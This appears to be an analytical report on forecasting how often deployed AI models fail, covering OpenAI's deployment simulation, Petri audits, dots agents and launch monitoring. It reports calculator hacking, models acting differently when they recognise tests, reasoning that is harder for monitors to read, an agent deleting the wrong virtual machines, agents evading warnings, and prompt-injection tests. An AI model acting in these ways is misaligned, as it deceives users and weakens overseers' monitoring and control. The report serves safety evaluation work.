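News coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* emphasized that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 92% of large changes, compared with 54% for standard tests. These percentages are 12 and 7 out of 13 cases, all involving disallowed content and pooled over the three releases. A change counted as large if the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

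Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were about extremism. Every model passed all the difficult extremism prompts, so the test always predicted no change, while the real rate changed by factors of between 2.5 and 18. This is a defect of one set of prompts. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. When small changes were also counted, the simulation was right in 20 cases out of 27 and the difficult prompts in 16.

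Before launch, though, a developer has only the forecasts, so it needs to know how often a forecast of a large change comes true. The paper's category figures allow a rough estimate. The simulation forecast a change by a factor of 1.5 or more in 12 of the 27 cases. The direction was right in 10 of them, but the real change was that large in only 7. A forecast of a large increase is therefore a good reason to investigate before release and to watch that category closely afterwards, but a weak reason to hire reviewers for it.

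### Predicting how often it will happen

OpenAI reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. For example, if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Some errors were much larger. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
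| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very useful because the rate tripled, which nobody could have predicted from the old rate. The old rates were more accurate than the forecasts for harassment and made-up facts. The forecasts were too low for 8 of the 11 kinds of disallowed content.

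Across the three releases, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Any method that can tell rare behaviours from common ones will score well on this measure, because the categories range from a few cases per 100,000 replies to several hundred. The correlation barely distinguishes the methods for GPT-5.4, where a calculation from the published figures gives about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for the old GPT-5.2 rates. The median errors are also nearly equal, at around a factor of 1.5.

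The formal comparison had the same outcome. For a forecast rate p, and K cases found in N real replies, Williams and colleagues calculated this score, where lower is better:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. Common behaviours affect this average most. The simulation's gain on lying about tools and its loss on made-up facts almost cancelled out, and the next largest effect on the average was its loss on calculator hacking.

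The simulation was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. The old rate is necessarily a better prediction the less the rate has changed, so this split mostly follows from how the two methods work. A capacity plan could start from last month's rates and use the simulation to find the categories where those rates may no longer apply.

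For harassment, the simulation gave a rate of 36.5 for the new model and 37.6 for GPT-5.2, so the fair conclusion before launch was that little would change. Comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would misleadingly suggest a clear improvement, because the simulation found too few cases for both models. Comparing one simulation with another removes much of this shared bias, and OpenAI later adopted the practice in its published forecasts.

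### The registered forecasts and their corrections

Researchers preregister a study by recording their predictions and analysis plan before they see the results, so that they cannot adjust either to fit. Williams and colleagues did this only for GPT-5.4. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the real rates were already available.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts went through three versions. The p-values below are the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if it were no better than the alternative.

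| Version | Better than the old rates | Better than the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release, 6 March 2026 | 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Revised after release, but before the researchers saw the results, 20 April | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after they saw the results | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

In April the researchers made the replay more realistic, which changed the forecasts but not the categories, the scoring or the tests. They looked at the real rates for the first time the next day. They then found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. A programming error had made the forecasts from the difficult prompts worse than they should have been, and someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

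The final result against the difficult prompts is just inside the usual limit of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues warn that it is not confirmatory. A confirmatory test needs inputs that nobody could change after seeing the outcome. Once researchers know the results, even those acting in good faith can let them influence what they recheck and when they stop. These corrections went against the researchers' own method, which makes bias less likely, but the calculation is still not the one they registered.

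When GPT-5.4 launched, a developer relying on this method would have had only the March forecasts, shown in the table's top row. Those forecasts were not significantly better than either alternative, although the comparison with difficult prompts covered only nine categories, so only a large and consistent advantage would have been significant. The April forecasts are fair evidence that a more realistic replay helps.

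### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a new failure that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. In an earlier post quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI traced the behaviour to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools.

Nobody had written a test for calculator hacking because nobody had thought of it. When Williams and colleagues later replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated audit detected the behaviour. The old conversations only had to contain questions on which the new model would do it, not examples of the behaviour itself. This is the best evidence that replay can reveal failures that nobody has defined. But it is a single, fairly common failure, and the researchers knew about it before they ran the audit.

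The prediction for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear around 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The audit of real conversations found nothing new. This supports the prediction only if the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs at least 10 times, and calculator hacking is the only real example that supports that assumption. The failure in the example service is rarer than 3 in 100,000 replies, so a clean audit would not rule it out.

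Once OpenAI knew about calculator hacking, it could forecast the rate, but that forecast had the largest error in the study. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. On a service with 10 million replies a day, a developer would have planned for 170 cases a day and got 3,520. If it had used GPT-5.2's old rate instead, it would have planned for 1,100. Calculator hacking does little direct damage, but an error of this size in a category like self-harm would overwhelm the reviewers. Williams and colleagues accept that such errors limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

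### Imperfect replay and changed usage

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations after release. The openings then match real use, so any remaining difference from the real rate comes from the replay. The total error is the product of two ratios:

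forecast / real rate = (replay on new openings / real rate) × (replay on old openings / replay on new openings)

The ratio in the first bracket measures the error from imperfect replay, and the other measures the error from changed usage. These errors can partly cancel. If imperfect replay reduces an estimate to a quarter of the correct value and changed usage doubles it, the forecast is half the real rate, which is a smaller error than imperfect replay alone would cause.

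The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its own software but cannot control what people ask. However, the openings for the GPT-5.4 forecast were only a few months old and came from a very similar product, so changes in how people use the product could cause larger errors after a bigger update.

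Rates also vary while the same model is in use. In weekly figures for the earlier releases, the typical variation within one release was larger than the typical change from one release to the next, although the biggest differences were between releases. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions and other settings during these periods, so not all of the variation came from users. The researchers drew the conversation openings for their forecasts from a long period, and they now think the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

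This variation affects monitoring as well as forecasting. If a failure rate normally rises or falls by half from week to week, an alarm that sounds whenever the rate is 50% above the forecast will often sound when nothing is wrong. Before launch, the developer can measure the normal variation in the old model's records and set the alarm threshold to allow for it.

### Does the model know that it is being tested?

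Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, it will behave worse in real use than it did in testing. OpenAI wrote in a March 2026 post that evaluation awareness had influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend.

Real conversations contain few of the clues that let a model recognize a test. Williams and colleagues used three measures to compare real use of GPT-5.2, a simulation of that use, and a set of conventional tests.

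| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reading the conversation afresh, classifies it as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| The model reasons about how people or programs are overseeing it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

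Conventional tests contained obvious clues that they were tests, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file with a name like "solution.py". When GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The simulation is much closer to real use than the other tests. But this experiment used GPT-5.2 to replay its own conversations. Before a release, the earlier replies in each conversation come from the previous model, and the experiment did not test whether a new model would notice that they do not sound like its own. The measures in the lower two rows also count only what a model writes in its reasoning, so they would miss any awareness it does not write down.

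The graders for dishonest behaviour also depend on written reasoning. For example, to decide whether a model presented a made-up fact as true, a grader looks for signs in the reasoning that the model knew it was false. If later models reason less openly, the graders will find fewer cases even if the models are no more honest. OpenAI has reported such a decline in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. According to Astra's system card (the safety report published with a model), monitors can tell less from its reasoning than from that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

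### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its work depends on things outside the conversation. It may make hundreds of tool calls, such as reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. The files have usually changed since the original task. If the developer connected an unreleased model to live systems for the test, the model could delete data or leak secrets.

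Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the new agent issued a command, this simulator wrote the response that the real tool would probably have given. The researchers used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, all of them tasks for which they had a full copy of the code. They gave the simulator several aids:

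- the record of the original task, so that the same command got the same result, including temporary faults
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator could run commands
- a database of responses that tools had given to similar commands in other tasks
- read-only access to network services

Reproducing unexpected tool failures is important because they often lead models to misbehave. The original record becomes less useful as the new agent's actions diverge from the old one's.

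To test the realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. A judge that was guessing would choose the simulation 50% of the time. This judge chose it 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. The judge was not easy to fool, because the researchers had refined its instructions and the simulator's in turn over eight rounds. But a stronger judge might still see a difference, and realistic tool responses do not guarantee correct failure rates. As a more direct test, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, and the rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones.

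OpenAI has since used the method to assess internal deployment. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the judge picked out the real run 52.5% of the time. OpenAI graded misbehaviour by severity from 0 to 4 and found level 3 misbehaviour in 0.01% of cases for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Level 3 covers actions that users would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

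In its July 2026 system card, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size. In one case, a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines, but Sol could not find them and deleted work on three others instead. The agreement between the forecast and the monitoring is the best sign so far that the method works for agents. But some of the replayed tasks came from internal use of an almost finished version of Sol, so the agreement does not show that OpenAI could have had the warning before internal use began. Sol itself was the judge this time, and it took the simulation for the real run only 42% of the time. The replay may have been less realistic, or Sol may be a better judge.

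In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation of GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor judged Astra by its written reasoning, as OpenAI's monitor had judged Sol, part of the difference could be because Astra's reasoning is harder to interpret.

### Testing without private conversations

Outside researchers cannot repeat OpenAI's main comparison without its private records, and no other AI company appears to have published an equivalent. But they can replay public conversations, such as the million in WildChat, which were collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

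The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

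*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. In 95% of cases, the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is precise enough to tell a very rare failure from a common one, but not to plan staffing. Replaying the WildChat conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its real rate, even though the conversations are older than the behaviour.

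The forecasts were far worse in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. The average error in these categories was about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors can dominate such an average, which may be why it differs so much from the overall figures. The weakness is unsurprising because about two thirds of the conversations sampled from WildChat had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agent-like work is much less common than in Codex, so the test provides little evidence about coding agents.

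Public conversations also let researchers compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations, the two rankings were almost identical. This agreement is hard to interpret because Petri is meant to detect serious failures such as deception, while most WildChat conversations are mundane. Both rankings may largely reflect ordinary quality. Sheahan and Carroll also warn that an OpenAI judge may be biased towards OpenAI models. They got nearly the same ranking with a different judge, but that was also an OpenAI model.

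A smaller company whose product is a general chatbot could use WildChat to compare models before buying access to one. If its product has a different purpose and no traffic of its own, the company would need to forecast the model's behavior another way.

### Forecasts published since the study

OpenAI now publishes forecasts from deployment simulation in its system cards at launch. In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, it called the method "still experimental" and said some estimates had significant biases. It was more confident in the GPT-5.6 card in July. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 overall, but with about 40% more sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health. It also forecast that the new model would conceal uncertainty 10% less often and falsely claim to have completed work about 30% less often. It found no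 calculator hacking.

OpenAI reported these four changes because they were statistically significant at the 10% level, but it did not correct for testing many categories. At that level, up to one in ten categories would look significant by chance even if nothing had changed, so some of the smaller forecast changes may not be real.

The replay itself had improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI did not check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against the real rates, because it had changed its procedure so much since April that the two were no longer comparable. It said it would prioritise making such checks possible in future.

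The published numbers suggest that the changes were large. In April, OpenAI estimated that 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its harassment policy. In July, it forecast 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and reported no significant difference between the two models in that category. The new procedure must therefore have put GPT-5.5 near 8.6 as well, about a sixth of the April estimate. When the July figure arrived, a developer that had sized its review team from the April figure could not have told whether its users had become safer or its measurements had changed.

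To avoid this, a developer can keep the old graders and replay software working until the check is complete, even after it has built better ones. Alternatively, it can rerun the old forecast with the new procedure. It would then need to keep the sampled openings and the old model at least until the check is complete, and to agree on this with its privacy staff before the conversations are due to be deleted.

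## What can be forecast when the product has no predecessor?

Replaying earlier conversations through a new model works only if they contain situations where the model could show the failure the developer wants to count. When a product gives a model a new power, such as sending email, no such conversations exist. The developer would learn very little about how the model uses email from replaying even a million earlier chats, because the people in them had no inbox connected and did not ask the model to send emails.

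Agents that start work on their own are even harder to forecast. OpenAI launched such agents, called dots, in September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On 'Dots' Agents, Cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol Model At DevDay 2026* (2026). Deployment simulation needs a user's message for the new model to answer, but a dot may start work because an email has arrived. The developer also can't easily simulate the new tools, since it has few records of how they respond to an agent.

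That leaves several weaker kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling (listing who or what could cause harm with the new power, and how) | Which harms are possible and which would be worst | How often any of them will happen |
| Records from the nearest existing product | Rough number of users, and rates of failures that both products share | Anything that depends on the new power |
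| Trials by employees | Failures on ordinary tasks, and tasks per person per day | Misuse, and failures with inexperienced users |
| Conversations with simulated users | Whether failures build up over a long task | How often real users set such tasks |
| Automated audits in invented scenarios | Whether the model misbehaves under pressure, and which of two models does so more | The failure rate in ordinary use |
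| Expert forecasts | A range for a number that nobody can measure yet | Whether the range is right, until after launch |

### Threat models and the nearest product

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists three areas of risk for the company's first agent that operated a computer: harmful tasks, model mistakes and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or email to take control of the agent. Harmful tasks come from users, mistakes from the model and prompt injections from outsiders, so a developer needs to monitor what users ask for, what the agent does and what it reads. The list is useful for planning monitoring even though it contains no numbers.

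OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had a predecessor, Operator. The *ChatGPT agent system card* describes how OpenAI extended the controls from Operator's preview and added safeguards because the new agent would reach more users and could type commands into a terminal. Other developers can copy this approach by listing every difference between the new product and the nearest old one. The old failure rates are a reasonable first guess only for tasks that none of the differences affect.

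A competitor's product can help developers forecast volume. Meta released an agent called Muse less than a month before OpenAI launched dots, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that Muse quickly reached millions of downloads. But Muse was a consumer product, while dots were at first available only on some business plans and on Pro plans costing at least $100 a month. Muse's figures would therefore have been far too high for dots' first weeks. They became more relevant in December, when OpenAI opened dots to the $20 Plus plan. By then, more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

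### Anthropic's computer-use launch

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company forecast misuse of a tool that let its Claude models operate a computer. Tests before the launch showed that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before the launch, Anthropic responded by developing new ways to detect misuse and an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of it, and it also added protections against prompt injection.

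The tests indicated what kind of misuse to expect, but not how many spammers would come, because that also depends on the price, competing tools and how quickly spammers hear about the product. The option to disable the tool doesn't require such a forecast, since it is equally useful however many spammers come. It also works against kinds of misuse that nobody foresaw. If there is a false alarm, disabling the tool does less harm than a ban, because the wrongly suspected customer loses one tool but keeps the account.

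Spam is hard to recognise in a single conversation, because one polite sales email looks harmless even if the same account has sent 5,000 of them. To monitor computer use, Anthropic has a model summarise individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for account-level problems. A developer that expects this kind of misuse needs, from the first day, logs that link an account's sessions.

Anthropic does not report how much spam followed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the forecast was accurate or some other misuse was more common. The case shows that a forecast without numbers can be enough to decide what to build, but not that such forecasts are usually right.

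### What OpenAI forecast for dots

OpenAI published its safety tests of dots on launch day, in an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The appendix covers the model's behaviour in detail but contains no forecast of how many people would use dots, how many would misuse them or how often dots would fail in real use.

Some of the evidence came from OpenAI's own employees, who already had dots. OpenAI used their records to test Auto-review, a separate model that checks certain actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. To see how often Auto-review would block ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 5,000 unedited employee requests. To create dangerous cases, it had GPT-6 Astra edit records of employees' sessions so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by removing the words that gave the user's permission. There were 30 cases for each of six threats: disclosing data, destroying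 things, spending money, misusing access, sending unauthorised messages and misjudging what the user had authorised. Auto-review did slightly worse on the last threat.

This is a clever way to get realistic examples of failures that have not happened yet. But OpenAI chose how many dangerous cases to create, so the test measures how many Auto-review catches, not how many will occur. Employees also use the agent differently from customers. For this reason, OpenAI warns elsewhere in the card that its forecasts from internal coding tasks are not a direct measure of safety outside the company.

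Other tests used simulated people and events. OpenAI saw no failures in several of them. For each of these, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, calculated below from OpenAI's counts.

| Simulated test of dots | Failures | 95% upper bound, if the cases are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails mixed with ordinary ones | 0 of 16,600 | 1 in 5,500 |
| Malicious emails that an attacking model refined after each failure | 0 of 2,638 | 1 in 880 |
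| Tasks with misleading hints about what to do | 0 of 151 | 1 in 50 |
| Tasks in which the user's permission changed partway | 0 of 17 | 1 in 6 |

The 16,600 emails came in 100 batches of 166. If a dot that resists the first attack in a batch tends to resist the rest, there were effectively only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound on the attack success rate rises from 1 in 5,500 to 3%. Even at 1 in 5,500, if 100,000 dots each received one such email a week, there could still be about 18 successful attacks a week. The tests don't measure how many malicious emails dots will receive. Human testers also found some weaknesses. OpenAI changed the rules on when a dot must ask for confirmation, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It judged the remaining known weaknesses acceptable because attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions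 from the user or advanced techniques.

OpenAI also tested whether the new feature, dots' ability to keep working for long periods, causes problems. It gave Astra simulated time budgets ranging from 4 minutes to a year and measured how often it tried to get round a warning. The rate was 17.2% with the shortest budget and 15.0% with the longest, so more time did not seem to make this failure more common. However, Astra used less simulated time in the one-year tests, so the rate may be lower only because it did less work.

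A sequence of tasks did make a difference. Each test had an initial task, five or ten related tasks and a final task, and what the dot was allowed to do often changed without the user saying so. OpenAI found moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of tests with five related tasks and 19.7% of tests with ten. If every task carried the same risk, going from seven tasks to twelve would have raised the rate to only about 14%. The risk per task may therefore grow as the work continues, although the gap between 14% and 19.7% could be due to chance. There were no severe violations. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the percentages do not predict how often customers will see violations, but they are a good reason to record how many tasks each dot has already done.

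At launch, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* said that use of dots would not count towards customers' allowances for a month and that the company would set the terms afterwards. At the end of October, McNeal (2026) reported in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* that the extended limits would continue. Waiting lets a company base its limits on real demand, but people may use an agent more when it costs them nothing extra. The company also needs enough reviewers and computing power for the first month, when it knows least about demand.

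### Automated audits with Petri

Anthropic's Petri tool can give a model any power that someone can describe in words. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) explains that Petri uses three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The target is the model under test. The auditor invents a scenario and plays every other part in it, including the user and the tools. The judge then reads the conversation and grades how far the target showed the unwanted behaviour.

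The auditor starts from a short instruction about what to test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used the 181 instructions that came with Petri's second version. Normally the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. This makes it good at finding failures, but a failure that appears on its fifth attempt is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

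The judge's scores also don't measure how often a model fails. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82 on Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores are more concerning. An average of about 2.8 could mean that nearly every conversation was slightly worrying, or that one in five scored 10 and the rest scored 1. These two cases would require very different response plans.

Scores also depend on how the audit is set up. *ANCHOR* (2026), which audits agents that work through typed commands, gave its auditor tools for creating realistic project files and company systems, and the overall harm score rose from 82.1 to 85.9. A developer that improved its audit between two releases could mistake a change like this for a change in the model.

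The main weakness of invented scenarios is that they can seem unrealistic, because the auditor may contradict itself or give the target clues that it is being tested. Even replays of real tasks have this problem to some extent. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 8.83% of them, compared with 0.75% in the original work, which several models had done. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) proposes starting each audit with a real, harmless coding session from a public collection and then having the auditor take over for several turns. For a product with a new capability, a developer could start from a real session and introduce the new tool partway through, but the part that uses the tool would still be invented.

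### Why a correct ranking does not give a failure rate

Petri's ranking of 11 models and the one that Sheahan and Carroll made from WildChat had a rank correlation of 0.973, where 1 means identical order. It is calculated from d, the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings, and n, the number of models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

For 11 models, a correlation of 0.973 means that the squared differences in rank add up to 6. The rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Together, these figures imply that one model was two places out, two others were one place out and the remaining eight were in the same position in both rankings.

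Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the rankings. One is that ordinary chats reveal a general tendency towards safe or unsafe behaviour, which also determines how a model acts when the stakes are high. If so, an outsider could learn something about rare, serious failures from everyday conversations. The more cautious explanation is that common faults, such as inventing facts or agreeing to too much, strongly affect Petri's overall scores, so both rankings mostly reflect ordinary quality. The researchers don't know which is correct. Newer models also tended to do better under both methods, so some of the agreement may reflect the models' ages.

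Under either explanation, the ranking would not give a failure rate. Suppose three models fail in 1, 2 and 3 conversations per 100,000, and three others fail in 1, 2 and 3 per 100. Both sets have the same ranking, but on a service with 10 million conversations a day, the best model in the first set would produce 100 harmful conversations, and the best in the second would produce 100,000. To plan capacity, a developer also needs a measured failure rate for at least one of the models in a similar product, and no similar product exists for a new kind of agent.

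### Asking experts

Developers have no measurements for some numbers, such as the share of accounts that will belong to spammers. They can ask several people who have worked on fraud or abuse for low, central and high estimates. These people should answer separately so that they do not influence one another. The median of the central estimates is a reasonable starting point, and the most pessimistic answer can serve as the high scenario. However, the experts may all overlook the same thing, and nobody can check their estimates before launch.

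Experts can also point out failures that the developer has not thought of. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give outdated information. A developer whose threat model covered only attackers would have missed this problem. Anthropic then added a banner directing users who asked about the election to authoritative sources.

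### Low, central and high scenarios

Suppose the developer of the example service adds an agent that can read email and act on websites, and offers it to 1 million subscribers. It writes down three scenarios for each unknown:

| Unknown | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume: subscribers who use the agent on a given day | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Misuse: active accounts that send spam | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
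| Failure: tasks with a serious unauthorised action | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Each figure should have a stated source, even a poor one. For volume, the low figure could come from the company's last optional feature and the high one from a competitor's successful launch. For misuse, the low figure could be the rate of spam accounts in the existing chat service, and the high one the most pessimistic expert estimate. For failure, the low figure could come from an older coding agent. If employees had completed 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, the rule of three would give a high figure of 1 in 1,000. The rate among customers could be higher still, because they may give the agent riskier tasks than employees do. Each central figure is roughly the geometric mean of the low and high ones, which suits estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

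If each active user sets three tasks a day, the central scenarios give 300,000 tasks and 30 serious failures a day. Serious failures would range from about one every two days, if volume and failure rate are both at their low values, to 1,200 a day if both are at their high values. The central scenarios also give 100 spam accounts, with a range of 2 to 4,000.

The developer should decide before launch which observations would show that each scenario is wrong. It can count daily users to check the volume forecast. During the first week, it can also check a random sample of 3,000 active accounts for misuse and a random sample of 30,000 tasks for failures. Each sample size is three divided by the central scenario's rate, so the expected number of cases in either sample is 0.3 in the low scenario, 3 in the central one and 30 in the high one.

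| Scenario | The volume figure is wrong if, on the busiest day | The misuse or failure figure is wrong if the sample contains |
|---|---|---|
| Low | more than 5% of subscribers use the agent | 2 or more cases |
| Central | fewer than 5% or more than 20% use it | no cases, or 8 or more |
| High | fewer than 20% use it | 19 or fewer cases |

For misuse and failure, these limits would reject a correct scenario about 2% to 6% of the time. A single case would fit both the low and central scenarios, so the developer would have to keep preparing for the central one. If the sample of tasks contained 12 failures, all three scenarios would be wrong, and the best estimate would be 1 failure in 2,500 tasks, between the central and high figures.

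A low count of spam accounts in the first week is weaker evidence than a low count of failures, because spammers may not have discovered the agent yet. The failure count also depends on the grader, since people cannot read 30,000 tasks in a week. If the grader caught only half of the real failures, it would find none in the sample 22% of the time in the central scenario, instead of 5%. The developer would then need to double the sample before treating a count of zero as evidence that the central figure was too high.

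## Which monitors can run from the first day, and how are their thresholds set?

A developer can have most kinds of monitor ready when the first user arrives, but usually lacks the data to tune them. In the first weeks, a monitor may therefore flag far too many harmless conversations or miss many harmful ones.

| Monitor | What it examines | What it tends to miss | Use before there are usage data |
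|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifier | Each message or reply as it occurs | Harm that shows only across many conversations | Works if the developer can write examples of the harm |
| Offline monitor | Stored conversations, or all of an account's activity | Conversations the developer may not store | Ready, but has nothing to read |
| Reasoning and action monitor | An agent's written reasoning and tool calls | Intentions the model does not write down | Works, and employees' tasks can test it |
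| Clustering tool | Topics across many conversations | Rare failures | None, except on an older product's traffic |
| User reports | Whatever users notice and choose to report | Errors users don't recognise, and misuse they want to hide | The developer can only set up the reporting process |
| Bug bounty | Weaknesses that outsiders find for a reward | Anything the bounty's rules leave out | Works before launch |
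| Threat intelligence | Forums, black markets and industry reports | Attackers who tell nobody | Works, but few people discuss an unreleased product |

### What each monitor can see

A real-time classifier is a model that checks inputs or outputs as they occur and can block them. Anthropic makes its classifiers from Claude models and runs several at once, each for one kind of harm. If a classifier flags a likely request for spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply instead of blocking it. A false alarm then does little damage, so the classifier can respond to weaker signs. A simpler check compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with databases of known child abuse images. It needs no usage data, but it detects only images that are already in the databases.

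An offline monitor is a slower check that runs on stored conversations. Nobody is waiting for a reply, so the developer can use a larger model and give it more to read, including an account's other conversations. However, the harm may already have happened by the time the monitor runs. The monitor is also limited to the data the developer is allowed to store, which differs between consumer chat, business accounts and other settings.

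For agents, a monitor can read the model's written reasoning and tool calls as well as its replies. This can reveal a file deletion that the agent's final message doesn't mention, or a plan it hasn't yet carried out.

Anthropic's Clio groups conversations into broad topics, so that staff can study how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. It is good at revealing uses that nobody planned for. For example, it informed Anthropic's research on people who turn to Claude for emotional support. Tools like this are poor at finding rare failures. If a tool showed staff only topics with at least 1,000 conversations, the failure in the example service, which occurs 100 times a day, would take ten days to appear, and only if the tool grouped those conversations together.

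Rao and colleagues cite two limits that Clio's creators acknowledge. More detailed topics give more insight but less privacy, and the patterns in one company's traffic may not apply to another system with different users and abilities. A developer therefore cannot use Anthropic's findings to forecast how people will use its own product, but before launch it can run a similar tool on its older product to learn which topics are normal and recognise new ones.

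User reports are easy to collect and remain useful long after the complaint. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors and tested whether GPT-6 Astra would repeat them. It warns that these conversations are especially prone to errors, so the results do not give an error rate for ordinary use. User reports also provide little information about deliberate misuse, because someone who wanted harmful help has no reason to report receiving it.

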